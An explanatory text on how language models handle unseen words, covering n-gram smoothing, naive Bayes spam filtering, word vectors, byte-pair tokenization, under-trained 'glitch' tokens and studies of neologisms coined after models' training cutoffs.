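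Developers set the weights on text held out from the counting. If they used the training text itself, $\lambda_3$ would get all the weight, because the longest sequences always fit that text best, and unseen phrases would again get zero probability. The weights can also vary with the preceding words, so that long sequences get more weight where their counts are reliable.

Backoff, by contrast, consults the shorter sequence only when the longer one has a count of zero. This creates a problem of bookkeeping. The words that did follow "lunch" in the corpus already have probabilities that add up to 1, so nothing is left for the others unless the model first lowers the counts of the pairs it has seen. Stupid backoff, a method that Brants and colleagues published in 2007, skips this step. For pairs of words, with $N$ for the length of the corpus, it uses the score

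$$S(w \mid v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C(vw)}{C(v)} & \text{if } C(vw) > 0, \\[2ex] 0.4\,\dfrac{C(w)}{N} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

These scores add up to more than 1 and are therefore not probabilities, but a program can still use them to rank possible continuations.

How much should a model take from each count? Church and Gale's newswire experiment provides a direct answer. They grouped pairs of words by how often they occurred in the first 22 million words, then calculated how often the pairs in each group occurred on average in the second 22 million:

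| Count in the first half | Average count in the second half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000027 |
| 1 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 3.23 |
| 9 | 8.26 |

Jurafsky and Martin point out that for word pairs seen two or more times in the training text, the average count in held-out text of the same size is about 0.75 lower, whatever the training count. The average for pairs absent from the training text is very small only because there are about 75 billion such pairs.

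Absolute discounting subtracts a fixed amount $d$, such as 0.75, from every count above zero. This barely changes the counts of common word pairs. The count for "want to" drops from 608 to 607.25, whereas add-one smoothing cuts it to 238.

Kneser-Ney smoothing combines this discount with a better way of falling back on single words. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the problem with the unfinished sentence "I can't see without my reading". The next word should be "glasses", but a newspaper corpus may contain "Kong" more often, because "Hong Kong" is so common. A model that falls back on plain frequency would then prefer "Kong". Kneser-Ney instead counts how many different words come before each word:

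$$P_{\text{cont}}(w) = \frac{\text{number of different words that precede } w}{\text{number of different pairs in the corpus}}.$$

Suppose "Kong" occurs 1,000 times, always after "Hong", and "glasses" occurs 200 times, after 50 different words. By frequency "Kong" is five times as probable as "glasses", but by this measure "glasses" is 50 times as probable as "Kong". The full formula for pairs is

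$$P_{\text{KN}}(w \mid v) = \frac{\max(C(vw) - d,\, 0)}{C(v)} + \lambda(v)\,P_{\text{cont}}(w),$$

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{d}{C(v)} \times (\text{number of different words that follow } v).$$

The weight $\lambda(v)$ is the total probability freed by the discounts. "Lunch" occurs 341 times in the restaurant corpus. If 60 different words followed it, the model would reserve $0.75 \times 60/341$, or about 13%, for the fallback. After a word like "Hong", which almost always has the same successor, it would reserve very little. The method sets aside more probability for new continuations after words whose successors vary more in the corpus.

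Chen and Goodman (1999) compared many smoothing methods, whereas most earlier studies had compared two methods on one or two corpora. According to the summary in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, a modified version of Kneser-Ney, with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more, consistently did best. This version became the standard for count-based models.

Even Kneser-Ney smoothing does not distinguish word pairs missing by chance from those that grammar rules out. If a corpus lacks "the the", the model falls back on the number of different words that precede "the". That number is very large, so the pair gets far more probability than it should.

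### New words in a simple filter

A filter can meet the same gap with single words. Naive Bayes was one of the earliest machine-learning methods for separating spam from ordinary email. It builds one table of word frequencies from spam and another from ordinary messages. It ignores the order of the words and multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent, so the odds that a message is spam are

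$$\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ordinary})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{ordinary})}.$$

Jurafsky and Martin note that each table is in effect a language model for single words, and it too contains zero probabilities. If "seminar" occurs in the ordinary training messages but never in the spam, then without smoothing, every message containing "seminar" would have zero odds of being spam. Spammers could then get any message past the filter by adding that word.

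Add-one smoothing is a common solution in spam filtering, but it fails for word pairs, probably in large part because the denominators are smaller. Adding 50,000 imaginary words to a million words of spam changes the frequencies by only about 5%, whereas in the word-pair counts the imaginary occurrences of "want" outnumbered the real ones.

If a word in a new message is missing from both tables, the standard treatment is to delete it before calculating the odds. Giving it a smoothed probability would add misleading evidence, because the effect on the odds would depend only on how much text each table came from. Jurafsky and Martin work through a small example with 14 words of negative film reviews and 9 words of positive ones. Add-one smoothing would make any unknown word weak evidence for a positive review, by a factor of about 1.17, because the positive sample is smaller. In their test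 review, "predictable with no fun", the classifier drops "with" because it has never seen the word. The remaining words favour a negative verdict by about 1.24 to 1, and the odds rise to almost two to one because three of the five training reviews were negative.

Dropping "with" does no harm because the word reveals nothing about a film, but dropping an unknown word does harm when it is the important one. Suppose 20% of a filter's training messages were spam, so the prior odds that a message is spam are 1 to 4. After the filter is trained, scammers begin to promote an invented currency called "quillcoin".

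One message reads "Claim your free quillcoin". In the training data "claim" was 10 times as frequent in spam as in ordinary messages, "free" was 8 times as frequent, and "your" was equally frequent in both. The filter deletes "quillcoin" and calculates

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 10 \times 8 \times 1 = 20.$$

The odds are 20 to 1 in favour of spam, a probability of about 95%, so the filter blocks the message without any information about the new word.

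Another message reads "Ask me about quillcoin". If "ask", "me" and "about" are equally frequent in both kinds of message, the calculation is

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The odds don't change, so the probability of spam stays at 20%, the same as for an empty message. With a threshold of 50%, the filter lets the message through.

### Sharing evidence between similar words

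The filter would make this mistake even if its training data contained hundreds of spam messages about other invented currencies, because it treats each word as a separate symbol. Krishna (2026), in lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a search for "Seattle motel" that should also find pages about a "Seattle hotel". If a program represents each word by a list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's own position, the lists for "motel" and "hotel" have their 1s in different places, so "motel" is no closer to "hotel" than to any other word.

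Smoothing has the same limitation. The 15 occurrences of "food to" in the restaurant corpus ought to make "lunch to" more plausible. The methods above can fall back on the frequency of "to" alone, but they cannot use counts for "food" to estimate probabilities for "lunch".

One can supply similarities between words by hand, as in the MPQA lexicon, which marks 6,885 words as positive or negative. If a classifier counts every word on the negative list as an instance of one feature, whatever it learns from "awful" also applies to "catastrophe", even if "catastrophe" never occurred in training. Jurafsky and Martin advise that such features may generalize better than individual words when training data are scarce or unlike the text in use, but that individual words work better when the data are plentiful and well matched. Researchers also built language models that grouped words into classes,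 but Chen and Goodman found that these added little to Kneser-Ney smoothing.

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, had a neural network learn the similarities while it learned to predict text. Each word $w$ has a vector $e(w)$, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A simple version of the network, which looks back three words, joins their vectors into one long list and computes

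$$h = \sigma\big(W\,[\,e(w_{t-3});\, e(w_{t-2});\, e(w_{t-1})\,] + b\big),$$

$$P(w_t \mid w_{t-3}, w_{t-2}, w_{t-1}) = \text{softmax}(Uh).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, and softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $U$, the list $b$ and the word vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and because the network calculates with these vectors, such words lead to similar predictions.

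*Neural Networks*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives an example. The training text contains "I have to make sure that the cat gets fed" but never has "gets fed" after "dog". The task is to predict the next word of "I forgot to make sure that the dog gets". A smoothed count model can estimate the probability of "fed" from how often it follows "gets", but that estimate would be the same if any other word replaced "dog". A neural model can give "fed" a high probability because the vector for "dog" is close to the one for "cat". Bengio and colleagues tested the method on two corpora in the first version of their paper, from 2000, and it predicted text much better than one of the best three-word count models of the time.

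A filter can use word vectors in the same way, for example by averaging the vectors of all the words in a message and passing the result to a classifier. The vectors can come from a much larger body of text than the labelled messages. If that text contained "quillcoin" in sentences like those about bitcoin, the two words would have similar vectors, and the filter could apply what it had learned from bitcoin spam. If "quillcoin" never appeared in the text, it would have no vector. Modern models avoid this problem by splitting unfamiliar words into subword tokens.

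Simple counts still account for much of what neural models predict. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' behaviour from word to word: how common a word is, how probable it is after the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to its context. Smoothed count models use the first two, and word vectors add the third. Shi and Penn note that count models also take fewer resources to train than neural models, and that combining one with Meta's Llama model gives better results than Llama alone.

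### Probability and meaning

A model can assign a phrase a sensible probability without representing what the phrase means. For example, Kneser-Ney smoothing can make "ruby slippers" more probable than "ruby of" without any information about shoes. Similarly, a model may correctly predict that a noun such as "quillcoin" could follow "ask me about", but that prediction doesn't indicate whether quillcoin is a fraud, a game or a brand of pen.

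Word vectors reduce this problem without removing it, because words can share contexts and still differ in ways that matter for the task. "Loved" and "hated" both fit into "I ___ that film". Giving them similar vectors does little harm to next-word prediction, but a classifier that separates good reviews from bad ones needs to distinguish the two words. Training on labelled reviews can teach it the difference for words that occur in those reviews.

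A low perplexity on a text doesn't show that a model has learned the particular distinction a filter needs, even though large language models learn a great deal about language, including meaning, from predicting words. Jurafsky and Martin advise developers to confirm any improvement in perplexity on the real task, because lower perplexity usually, but not always, comes with better performance. A filter has to estimate whether a text is harmful, and harmful texts can be highly predictable. "Look at that gammon" is an ordinary sequence of English words whether "gammon" refers to meat or is an insult for a person.

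### When the new text comes from another source

Smoothing also depends on the corpus being a fair sample of the language the model will process. All of these methods estimate the probability of a missing phrase from other counts in the same corpus, so if the corpus is unlike that language, the estimates are wrong as well.

Jurafsky and Martin use models of Shakespeare and the *Wall Street Journal* to show an extreme mismatch between training and test texts. Their three-word model of Shakespeare generated "This shall forbid it should be branded, if renown made it empty." The three-word newspaper model generated a sentence beginning "They also point to ninety nine point six billion dollars". The four-word model of Shakespeare copied "It cannot be but so" from *King John*. Jurafsky and Martin conclude that statistical models are "pretty useless as predictors" when the training and test texts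 differ this much.

Smoothing would keep the Shakespeare model from assigning a newspaper report zero probability, but it would do little more. For a phrase such as "interest rates", the model would fall back on how Shakespeare used "rates". Interpolation weights tuned on held-out Shakespeare would also be wrong for the newspaper, because they would reflect how reliable long sequences are in his plays.

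Jurafsky and Martin recommend a training corpus of the same genre as the task, such as legal documents for a system that translates them or questions for one that answers them. They consider dialect equally important, especially for social media. They quote a tweet in Nigerian Pidgin whose writer advises someone to "beta get ur IT placement wiv twitter". A count model trained on American newspapers would have no useful counts for "beta get" or "wiv twitter", although it might have counts for "better get" and "with Twitter". A filter with these gaps can make more mistakes about some groups of speakers than others.

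Developers of programs that identify the language of a text have followed this advice. They used to rely on sources such as Wikipedia and newswire, but to cover more regions and social classes, they have added tweets from many countries, translations of the Bible and the Quran, slang websites and collections of African American English. These additions help with varieties of language that the developers knew about and could collect, but they would not help with "quillcoin", which nobody had used when the text was gathered.

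## How subword tokens represent new words

Smoothing can give an unseen pair of words some probability, but only if both words are in the model's vocabulary. Older language models had a fixed vocabulary, for example the 50,000 most common words in the corpus. Developers replaced every other word with a single "unknown" symbol, both in new text and in the training text, so the model learned how often the symbol occurs and which words surround it. "Ask me about quillcoin" became "Ask me about" followed by the symbol, and the model could then calculate a probability for the sentence.

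The replacement throws away the spelling, which is often a clue to the meaning. "Quillcoin", "soonish", a rare surname and a misspelling of "February" all become the same symbol. A filter can detect that a message contains an unfamiliar word, but it can tell a new insult from a new brand of tea only by the words around it.

The unknown symbol also makes perplexity misleading. A model whose vocabulary contained only that symbol would predict every text perfectly, with a perplexity of 1. This is an extreme case of Jurafsky and Martin's general rule that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies.

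Enlarging the vocabulary makes the unknown-word symbol rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Jurafsky and Martin cite a trillion-word corpus from Google with 13 million distinct words, not counting those that occur fewer than 40 times. Current models have vocabularies of roughly 30,000 to 260,000 entries.

### Byte-pair encoding

Modern models need so few entries because many of the entries are pieces of words. The most common way to choose the pieces is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often.

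Take a corpus of 18 words: "low" five times, "lowest" twice, "newer" six times, "wider" three times and "new" twice. A raised dot (·) marks the end of each word. The starting vocabulary is the dot and the ten letters that occur in these words. The algorithm counts every pair of adjacent symbols and finds "e" followed by "r" nine times, six in "newer" and three in "wider". The pair "r" and "·" also occurs nine times, and the algorithm can settle such ties either way. Here it joins "e" and "r" into a new token, "er", replaces the pair throughout the corpus and counts again. The first eight merges are:

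| Step | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 9 | er |
| 2 | er + · | 9 | er· |
| 3 | n + e | 8 | ne |
| 4 | ne + w | 8 | new |
| 5 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 6 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 7 | new + er· | 6 | newer· |
| 8 | low + · | 5 | low· |

The vocabulary now has 19 tokens. In practice, developers run tens of thousands of merges on a very large corpus, and most common English words become single tokens.

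To split new text, the tokenizer breaks each word into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. How often a pair occurs in the new text makes no difference. The word "lower" is not in the corpus, and it goes through these stages:

l o w e r · → l o w er · → l o w er· → lo w er· → low er·

"Lower", which is not in the corpus, becomes two tokens, "low" and "er·". "Lowest" is in the corpus but takes five (low, e, s, t, ·), because its ending is too rare to be merged.

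Since the tokenizer can always fall back on single letters, Jurafsky and Martin conclude that with this method "the test set can never contain unseen tokens." The toy vocabulary falls slightly short of this, because it has no "b" and so cannot represent "blow". Most modern tokenizers avoid the problem by starting from bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, "ñ" two, most Chinese characters three and emoji typically four. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes them all can represent any text in any script. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a study of faulty vocabulary entries, reports an exception in the coding model StarCoder2. Its vocabulary lacks one byte value, which hardly any real text contains. If that byte appears in the input, the model receives its end-of-document marker instead,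 which in effect acts as an unknown symbol.

### Building a meaning from the pieces

Representing a word is much easier than working out what it means. The tokenizer only outputs a list of tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, and its later layers have to combine these vectors into a useful representation, even if that combination of tokens never occurred in training.

Splitting a new word into subword tokens often works well. If "quillcoin" splits into "quill" and "coin", the model can use what it learned from "bitcoin" and "stablecoin" to infer that the word probably names a currency. If the unknown symbol replaced the word, the model could use only the rest of the sentence.

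The pieces can also mislead the model. BPE joins letters that often occur together, regardless of meaning, and the toy tokenizer splits "slower" into "s", "low" and "er·". The "er·" is the correct suffix, but "low" is an unrelated word. The tokenizer also produces "er·" from "tower", where it isn't a suffix. Both words are common enough in a real tokenizer's training text that it keeps them whole, so splits like these mostly affect rare and new words, for which the model has the least other evidence.

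Even when a new word is split in the right place, its parts can suggest a wrong literal reading. Jurafsky and Martin note that grammatical endings, such as the plural "-s", have predictable meanings, whereas the effect of a word-forming ending is often hard to predict exactly. The meaning of a compound is even harder to predict from its parts. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) gives the example of a translation system that rendered "doomscrolling" in Chinese as "doom rolling". "Doom" and "scrolling" are both ordinary words, but knowing them isn't enough to work out that the compound means reading bad news on a phone for hours.

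Blends and abbreviations give the model fewer clues to their meaning because they keep only parts of their source words. If "brunch" were new, a tokenizer might split it into "br", from "breakfast", and "unch", from "lunch", but those pieces also occur in "bread" and "crunch". Jurafsky and Martin's example of a really unusual word is the acronym GRPO, which a tokenizer may have to split into single letters. It stands for "group relative policy optimization", a method of training language models, and a reader who didn't know that couldn't work it out from the letters either.

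Misspellings and dialect spellings have familiar meanings but unfamiliar forms. In a Nigerian Pidgin tweet quoted by Jurafsky and Martin, "nyt" means "night". A vocabulary built mainly from standard English may have no token for "nyt", in which case the model receives fragments with no connection to the token for "night". The same tweet has "beta" for "better", and a tweet in African American English has "den" for "then". These words probably have their own tokens, but the model will have learned "beta" mostly as a software term and "den" mostly as an animal's home. Minor differences in form can also change how a word is split. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a single token for "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence, but splits the word into "Any" and "how" at the beginning of one.

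Tokenizers can split words in other languages into more pieces than English words, because most training text is English and most of the merges therefore go to English words. Jurafsky and Martin put a sentence from a Spanish recipe through a tokenizer and got 33 tokens for 16 words, with "hondo" (deep) split into "h" and "ondo". In the English translation, all 14 words stayed whole, and the total with punctuation was 18 tokens. Words in languages with less text on the web are split even further, often into single characters. Jurafsky and Martin list poorer representations of meaning, longer inputs and higher training costs among the consequences.

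Zheng and colleagues found that new words not derived from existing ones had both the most fragmented tokenization and the highest perplexity. But such words usually name new things as well, and a model would have trouble predicting them even if each had its own token, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from splitting them.

### Tokens that the model hardly ever saw

A token can be in the vocabulary and still be almost new to the model. After the eight merges, the 18 words of the toy corpus contain only 12 of the 19 tokens. The other seven (l, o, n, r, er, ne and lo) never occur because a later merge always absorbs them. For example, every "ne" has become part of "new", and every "lo" part of "low". The unseen word "lone" would still split into "lo", "ne" and "·", and a model trained on this corpus would have learned nothing about "lo" or "ne". Jurafsky and Martin's conclusion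 is true of the vocabulary, but a text can still contain tokens that were absent from the model's training.

Land and Bartolo found many such leftovers in real vocabularies. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan". People call these leftovers glitch tokens because a model that receives one may produce garbled text, repeat itself or answer about something else. The paper is named after the most famous one, "SolidGoldMagikarp".

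Besides leftover fragments, tokens can be under-trained because developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller body of text. A string may then be common in the tokenizer's training text but nearly absent from the model's, which is a distribution shift between two stages of building the same system. GPT-NeoX and OLMo have nearly the same tokenizer, but GPT-NeoX learned from the Pile, which also supplied the tokenizer's training text, and OLMo learned from other data. Land and Bartolo found that only 10 of the 993 tokens they tested in GPT-NeoX were severely under-trained, compared with 178 in OLMo. A single document is sometimes enough to create a token. StarCoder2 has one for "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German dialect, because one file sorted solutions to a word game by dialect.

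Land and Bartolo looked for these tokens in the models' own parameters. If a token never occurs in the input, training gives its vector no useful update. Many developers also use weight decay, a rule that shrinks parameters slightly at every step, which pulls the unused vector towards zero. An unusually short vector is therefore suspicious. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, and there the test is how closely a token's vector $e_i$ points in the same direction as $u$, the average vector of tokens known to be unused:

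$$d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}.$$

The smaller the distance $d_i$, the more likely the model never learned the token. Land and Bartolo then took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. This check confirmed 175 tokens in OLMo, and running it on the whole vocabulary of 49,575 raised the total only to 191. OLMo's training data are public, so they could also compare the vectors with how often each token occurred in the data, and the two matched closely.

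In models from 2024, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo recommended training the tokenizer on text representative of the model's training data, preparing both sets of text in the same way, and checking for under-trained tokens after small trial runs.

The problem persists in newer models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of similar failures in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. It also tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models and classed between 11.9% and 19.5% of entries as glitch tokens. That doesn't mean the problem has grown, because the paper's definition is much broader. A token fails if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and a model may use a word correctly while miscounting its letters. Between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting test.

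Odd vocabulary can result from heavy training on certain words as well as from too little. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) traces clusters of ethically troubling words in a small Qwen model to training text that contained them so often that they left a strong pattern in the model's parameters.

### What happens when the split changes

Researchers can use glitch tokens to study the effect of splitting on its own, because they can change the tokens without changing the text or the model. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge that creates each glitch token, so that the model receives its parts instead. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5%, respectively, of the tokens that had worked. Without the merge for "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the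 model failed at least one of the tests on it. The failure rate among split words must have been higher than 9.7% and 6.5%, because those percentages also include words whose tokens stayed the same.

So a model can make mistakes with a familiar word when the word is split into tokens in an unfamiliar way. However, the tests concern spelling and repetition more than meaning, and Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models handled unusual splits well.

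Their own repair leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces each glitch token with a sequence of well-learned tokens that spells the same text. A program tries up to eight promising sequences for each glitch token and keeps the one on which the model performs best. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average and broke no other tokens, because the program doesn't change them. One model mistook "fortawesome" for a fort-building game but correctly described an icon library when given "fort awesome". After the repair, it answered correctly without the space.

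The choice of pieces mattered more than their number. Tang and colleagues fixed 48% to 54% of the glitch tokens in three models when they spelled them out in single characters or bytes, and 85% to 89% when they chose the sequences by trial.

Better splits helped with more than spelling. Mean accuracy across five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8% on questions, copying and code completion involving glitch tokens. The text that followed a repaired token also became 3.8% more predictable. The models still got about a third of those tasks wrong, so better splits did not make up for everything they had failed to learn about rare strings.

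Training can also prepare a model for unfamiliar splits. BPE-dropout skips some merges at random, so the model is trained on several splits of the same word. Land and Bartolo noted in 2024 that nobody had compared the technique directly on state-of-the-art models.

### Larger and smaller units

Because of Zipf's law, the last merges in a large vocabulary produce very rare strings. Some developers use these entries for common phrases instead. SuperBPE, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, first runs ordinary BPE inside words and then allows merges across spaces. It encodes one 40-byte example in 7 tokens, compared with 13 for ordinary BPE. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers for Indian languages that share the first 90% of their vocabulary. One fills the remaining 10% with multi-word tokens and the other with more pieces of words. Small Llama models trained with the multi-word version had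 far fewer under-trained tokens. Even with phrase tokens, a newly coined word still has to be built from smaller pieces.

Other researchers have dropped the tokenizer and given the model raw bytes. A vocabulary of 256 bytes contains no fragments of usernames, and there is no English-heavy list of merges to determine which words stay whole. Byte input also includes the letters that "mornin" and "morning" share, which are missing from the input when each word is a separate token.

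Using bytes makes the input longer. The 40-byte example becomes 40 units instead of 13, and a standard transformer, which compares every unit with every other, makes more than nine times as many comparisons. Input length also varies by language, since a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. Land and Bartolo describe designs that recover some of the speed by adding special layers at the beginning and end of the network or by varying how much computation happens in the middle. In 2024 few developers had adopted them, and all ten of the open models that Tang and colleagues tested in 2026 use BPE.

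Byte input removes errors from a bad split or an under-trained token, but it adds no information about what a word means. The four bytes of "GRPO" represent the same four letters that a BPE tokenizer would fall back on, and a model whose training text lacked the term must still infer its meaning from the surrounding text.

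## What models understand of words coined near or after their training cutoff

A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. The text contains no words coined after that date, and it may contain only a few examples of a word coined shortly before it. Researchers first measured the effect of time on word prediction, then on tasks such as translation, and most recently on definitions.

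### Older training text, newer test text

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of the same neural language model, one on text written up to September 2017 and the other on the same amount of text, part of it from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted news articles and scientific abstracts from those two years. They needed the second model for comparison because document length varies from month to month and affects perplexity, so a rise in the first model's perplexity would prove little by itself.

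The model trained on older text had a perplexity 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on the abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened as the test articles got further from the cutoff. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Larger models declined in the same way, and a model trained on newer text could beat one 60% larger that was trained on older text.

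New words contribute little to these averages because most of them are rare. In the larger news collection, about 27% of each month's distinct words did not appear in the training period. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were common in the first news collection's test articles but absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. Perplexity was 110 on these words and 22 on all words.

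The model's perplexity was 695 on the first occurrence of such a word in an article. On the second, it was 76 if the first was still in the model's context and 2,719 if it was not. The model could evidently copy the word from earlier in the article, which requires no information about its meaning.

Kelvin Luu and colleagues studied practical tasks rather than prediction in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021). They fixed the period of the test data and varied the period of the training data, keeping the amount the same, so differences in scores could not come from some years being harder than others. Models trained for a task on older text did worse on newer text.

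### One new word in a sentence

Both studies measured the combined effect of new events, people, topics and words, while Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of new words. They collected 2,505 English neologisms, mostly from 2020 to 2023, for their benchmark, NEO-BENCH, and tested 100 of them in pairs of sentences, one with the neologism and the other with an established word in its place. A pair of this kind would be "doomscrolling is bad for my health" and "drinking is bad for my health". The replacements made equally plausible sentences but were not synonyms, because new words tend to name things for which the language has no short expression.

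GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services translated both versions into Chinese. They got 67% to 73% of the sentences right when every word was established, and 34% to 47% when one was new. Zheng and colleagues sorted the faulty translations into six types:

| Type of error | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Unnatural | The grammar was faulty |
| Literal | The output translated the new word, or the text around it, word for word |
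| Partial | Part of the sentence was missing |
| Mistranslation | An error in one part obscured the meaning of the whole |
| Copy | Part of the sentence stayed in English |
| Incomprehensible | None of the original meaning survived |

In the sentences with a new word, mistranslations were the most common error, at 27% of outputs on average, followed by literal translations at 14%. Errors in the sentences without a new word were more often minor grammar mistakes.

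Much of the drop in quality caused by new words did not show up in the automatic metrics that developers usually use to score translations. Human judges ranked Microsoft's Bing first of seven systems, but it came fifth or sixth on six of the seven metrics. The best metric had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, compared with 0.63 in an earlier evaluation on ordinary text. BLEU, which compares a translation with the wording of a reference, had a correlation of only 0.24. A good translation of a new word is often a paraphrase, which may share few words with the reference.

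Absence from the training text does not fully explain the errors. The systems also did worse on sentences with neologisms from before 2020 than on sentences without neologisms. For 64 of the 100 words, GPT-4 filled a gap with the right word, defined the word and recognized a correct definition, yet it correctly translated only 53% of the sentences containing those words. For words on which it failed at least two of these three tasks, it correctly translated 31% of the sentences.

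Perplexity was a poor predictor of how well the models handled a new word. Words not derived from existing ones had high perplexity, yet the models defined and translated them better than other neologisms. Blends of familiar word parts, such as "doomscrolling", had lower perplexity but were harder to translate.

Zheng and colleagues found that larger models did better. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 scored about 10 points higher than the 7-billion versions on filling gaps and 6 points higher on definitions. This is compatible with the 2021 result, because a larger model can start with higher scores and still get worse as its training text ages.

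### Korean words before and after each model's cutoff

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Zheng and colleagues did not split each model's results at its own training cutoff. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) splits results this way for 4,271 Korean neologisms and 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. One of the words, "gapbunssa", means a sudden awkward silence and combines one syllable from each of three words.

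About 69% of the entries come from reference works by lexicographers. A program found the rest in sources such as news, chats and video comments, and language models checked these entries. A Korean-language expert reviewed 200 of the automatically collected entries, and 95.5% passed. Each entry has a year of first known use. For 90% of the words that Kim and colleagues could check, that year is within one year of the lexicographers' date. The true date may be earlier, since a word can circulate before anyone records it. The collection covers only new forms, because it is harder to establish when an old word acquired a new sense.

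Three of the tasks measure understanding. In the first, the model receives a word and writes a one-sentence definition. The second adds one sentence in which somebody used the word. A language model from another company grades both kinds of definition as exact, partial or wrong, and only exact ones count in the main results. In the third task, the model chooses one of four expressions to fill a gap in a sentence, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. All the test words date from 2020 or later. The average scores, in percent, were:

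| Task | 13 proprietary models, before cutoff | After cutoff | 8 open-weight models, before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Define it with one sentence | 51.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| Choose it for a gap | 91.1 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 59.8 |

When given only the word, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 64.9% on words from before its cutoff and 25.8% on words from after it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol scored 57.5% and 19.5%. Upstage's Solar Pro 4, whose predecessor was optimized for Korean, dropped from 30.0% to 1.2%, so specializing in a language does not keep a model up to date with that language's new words.

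Models sometimes correctly defined words that appeared after their cutoff, mostly words whose parts reveal their meaning. The proprietary models correctly defined 19.5% of the most transparent words from after their cutoffs, but only 1.9% of the most opaque ones. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models inferred the meanings from the parts, rather than learning them from training text written after the stated cutoff.

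The way people form a word also affects how often models can define neologisms from before the cutoff. Among these older words, the proprietary models defined 39% of fixed sequences of nouns, 28% of blends and 23% of abbreviations. A sequence such as "rested youth" (young people who are neither working nor looking for work) keeps its words whole, unlike a blend or an abbreviation.

Kim and colleagues also reversed the task, giving each model the components of words it could not define and asking it to coin a word from them. The proprietary models' first choice was the real word in 37% of cases. In a smaller comparison, individual models formed words by the same method as Korean speakers 82% of the time. The models could therefore apply Korean word-formation patterns, but the same components can form several words, and only usage determines which one people adopt.

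In another experiment, groups of four copies of a model chatted about a concept that had no name. In 69% of the sessions with proprietary models, at least two copies ended up with the same name for it. Across all the models, 32% of these names were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the words that people had coined for the same concepts. The instructions influenced this result by listing ways to form new words.

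The scores after the cutoff are much less precise for the newest models, because few of the test words appeared after their cutoffs. In the first task, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a cutoff in 2021, was tested on 1,474 later words, and GPT-5.6 sol on 82. In the gap-filling task, GPT-5.6 sol had only 22 later words and chose correctly for all of them. Kim and colleagues tested models released as late as August 2026. They ran the reasoning models at low reasoning settings, so these models might score higher if they generated more reasoning before answering.

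### Words that are in the training text but too rare

A model may be unable to define a word even if the word appeared before its cutoff. Kim and colleagues compared five models year by year and found that each defined only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Some other models did worse, with Solar Pro 4 defining 1% of such words and EXAONE 4.5, an open-weight model from the Korean company LG, defining 4%.

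The cutoff year is an awkward unit, because it usually includes some months after the cutoff. A model with a cutoff in February could not have learned a word that appeared in June of the same year. Scores for earlier years avoid this problem. The table gives the percentage of words that three OpenAI models defined without a sentence, for words from the lexicographers' annual reports:

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
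|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 33 | 22 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 67 | 51 | 55 | 40 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | February 2026 | 71 | 60 | 62 | 46 | 41 |

All three models had to define the same words, so one can compare them as Luu and colleagues did. The whole of 2024 falls after GPT-4o's cutoff, and its score for that year is about a quarter of its score for 2020. GPT-5.6 sol's score for 2024 is more than half of its score for 2020, which suggests that later training text helps. But it still could not define 59% of the words from 2024, although its training text ran more than a year past the end of 2024.

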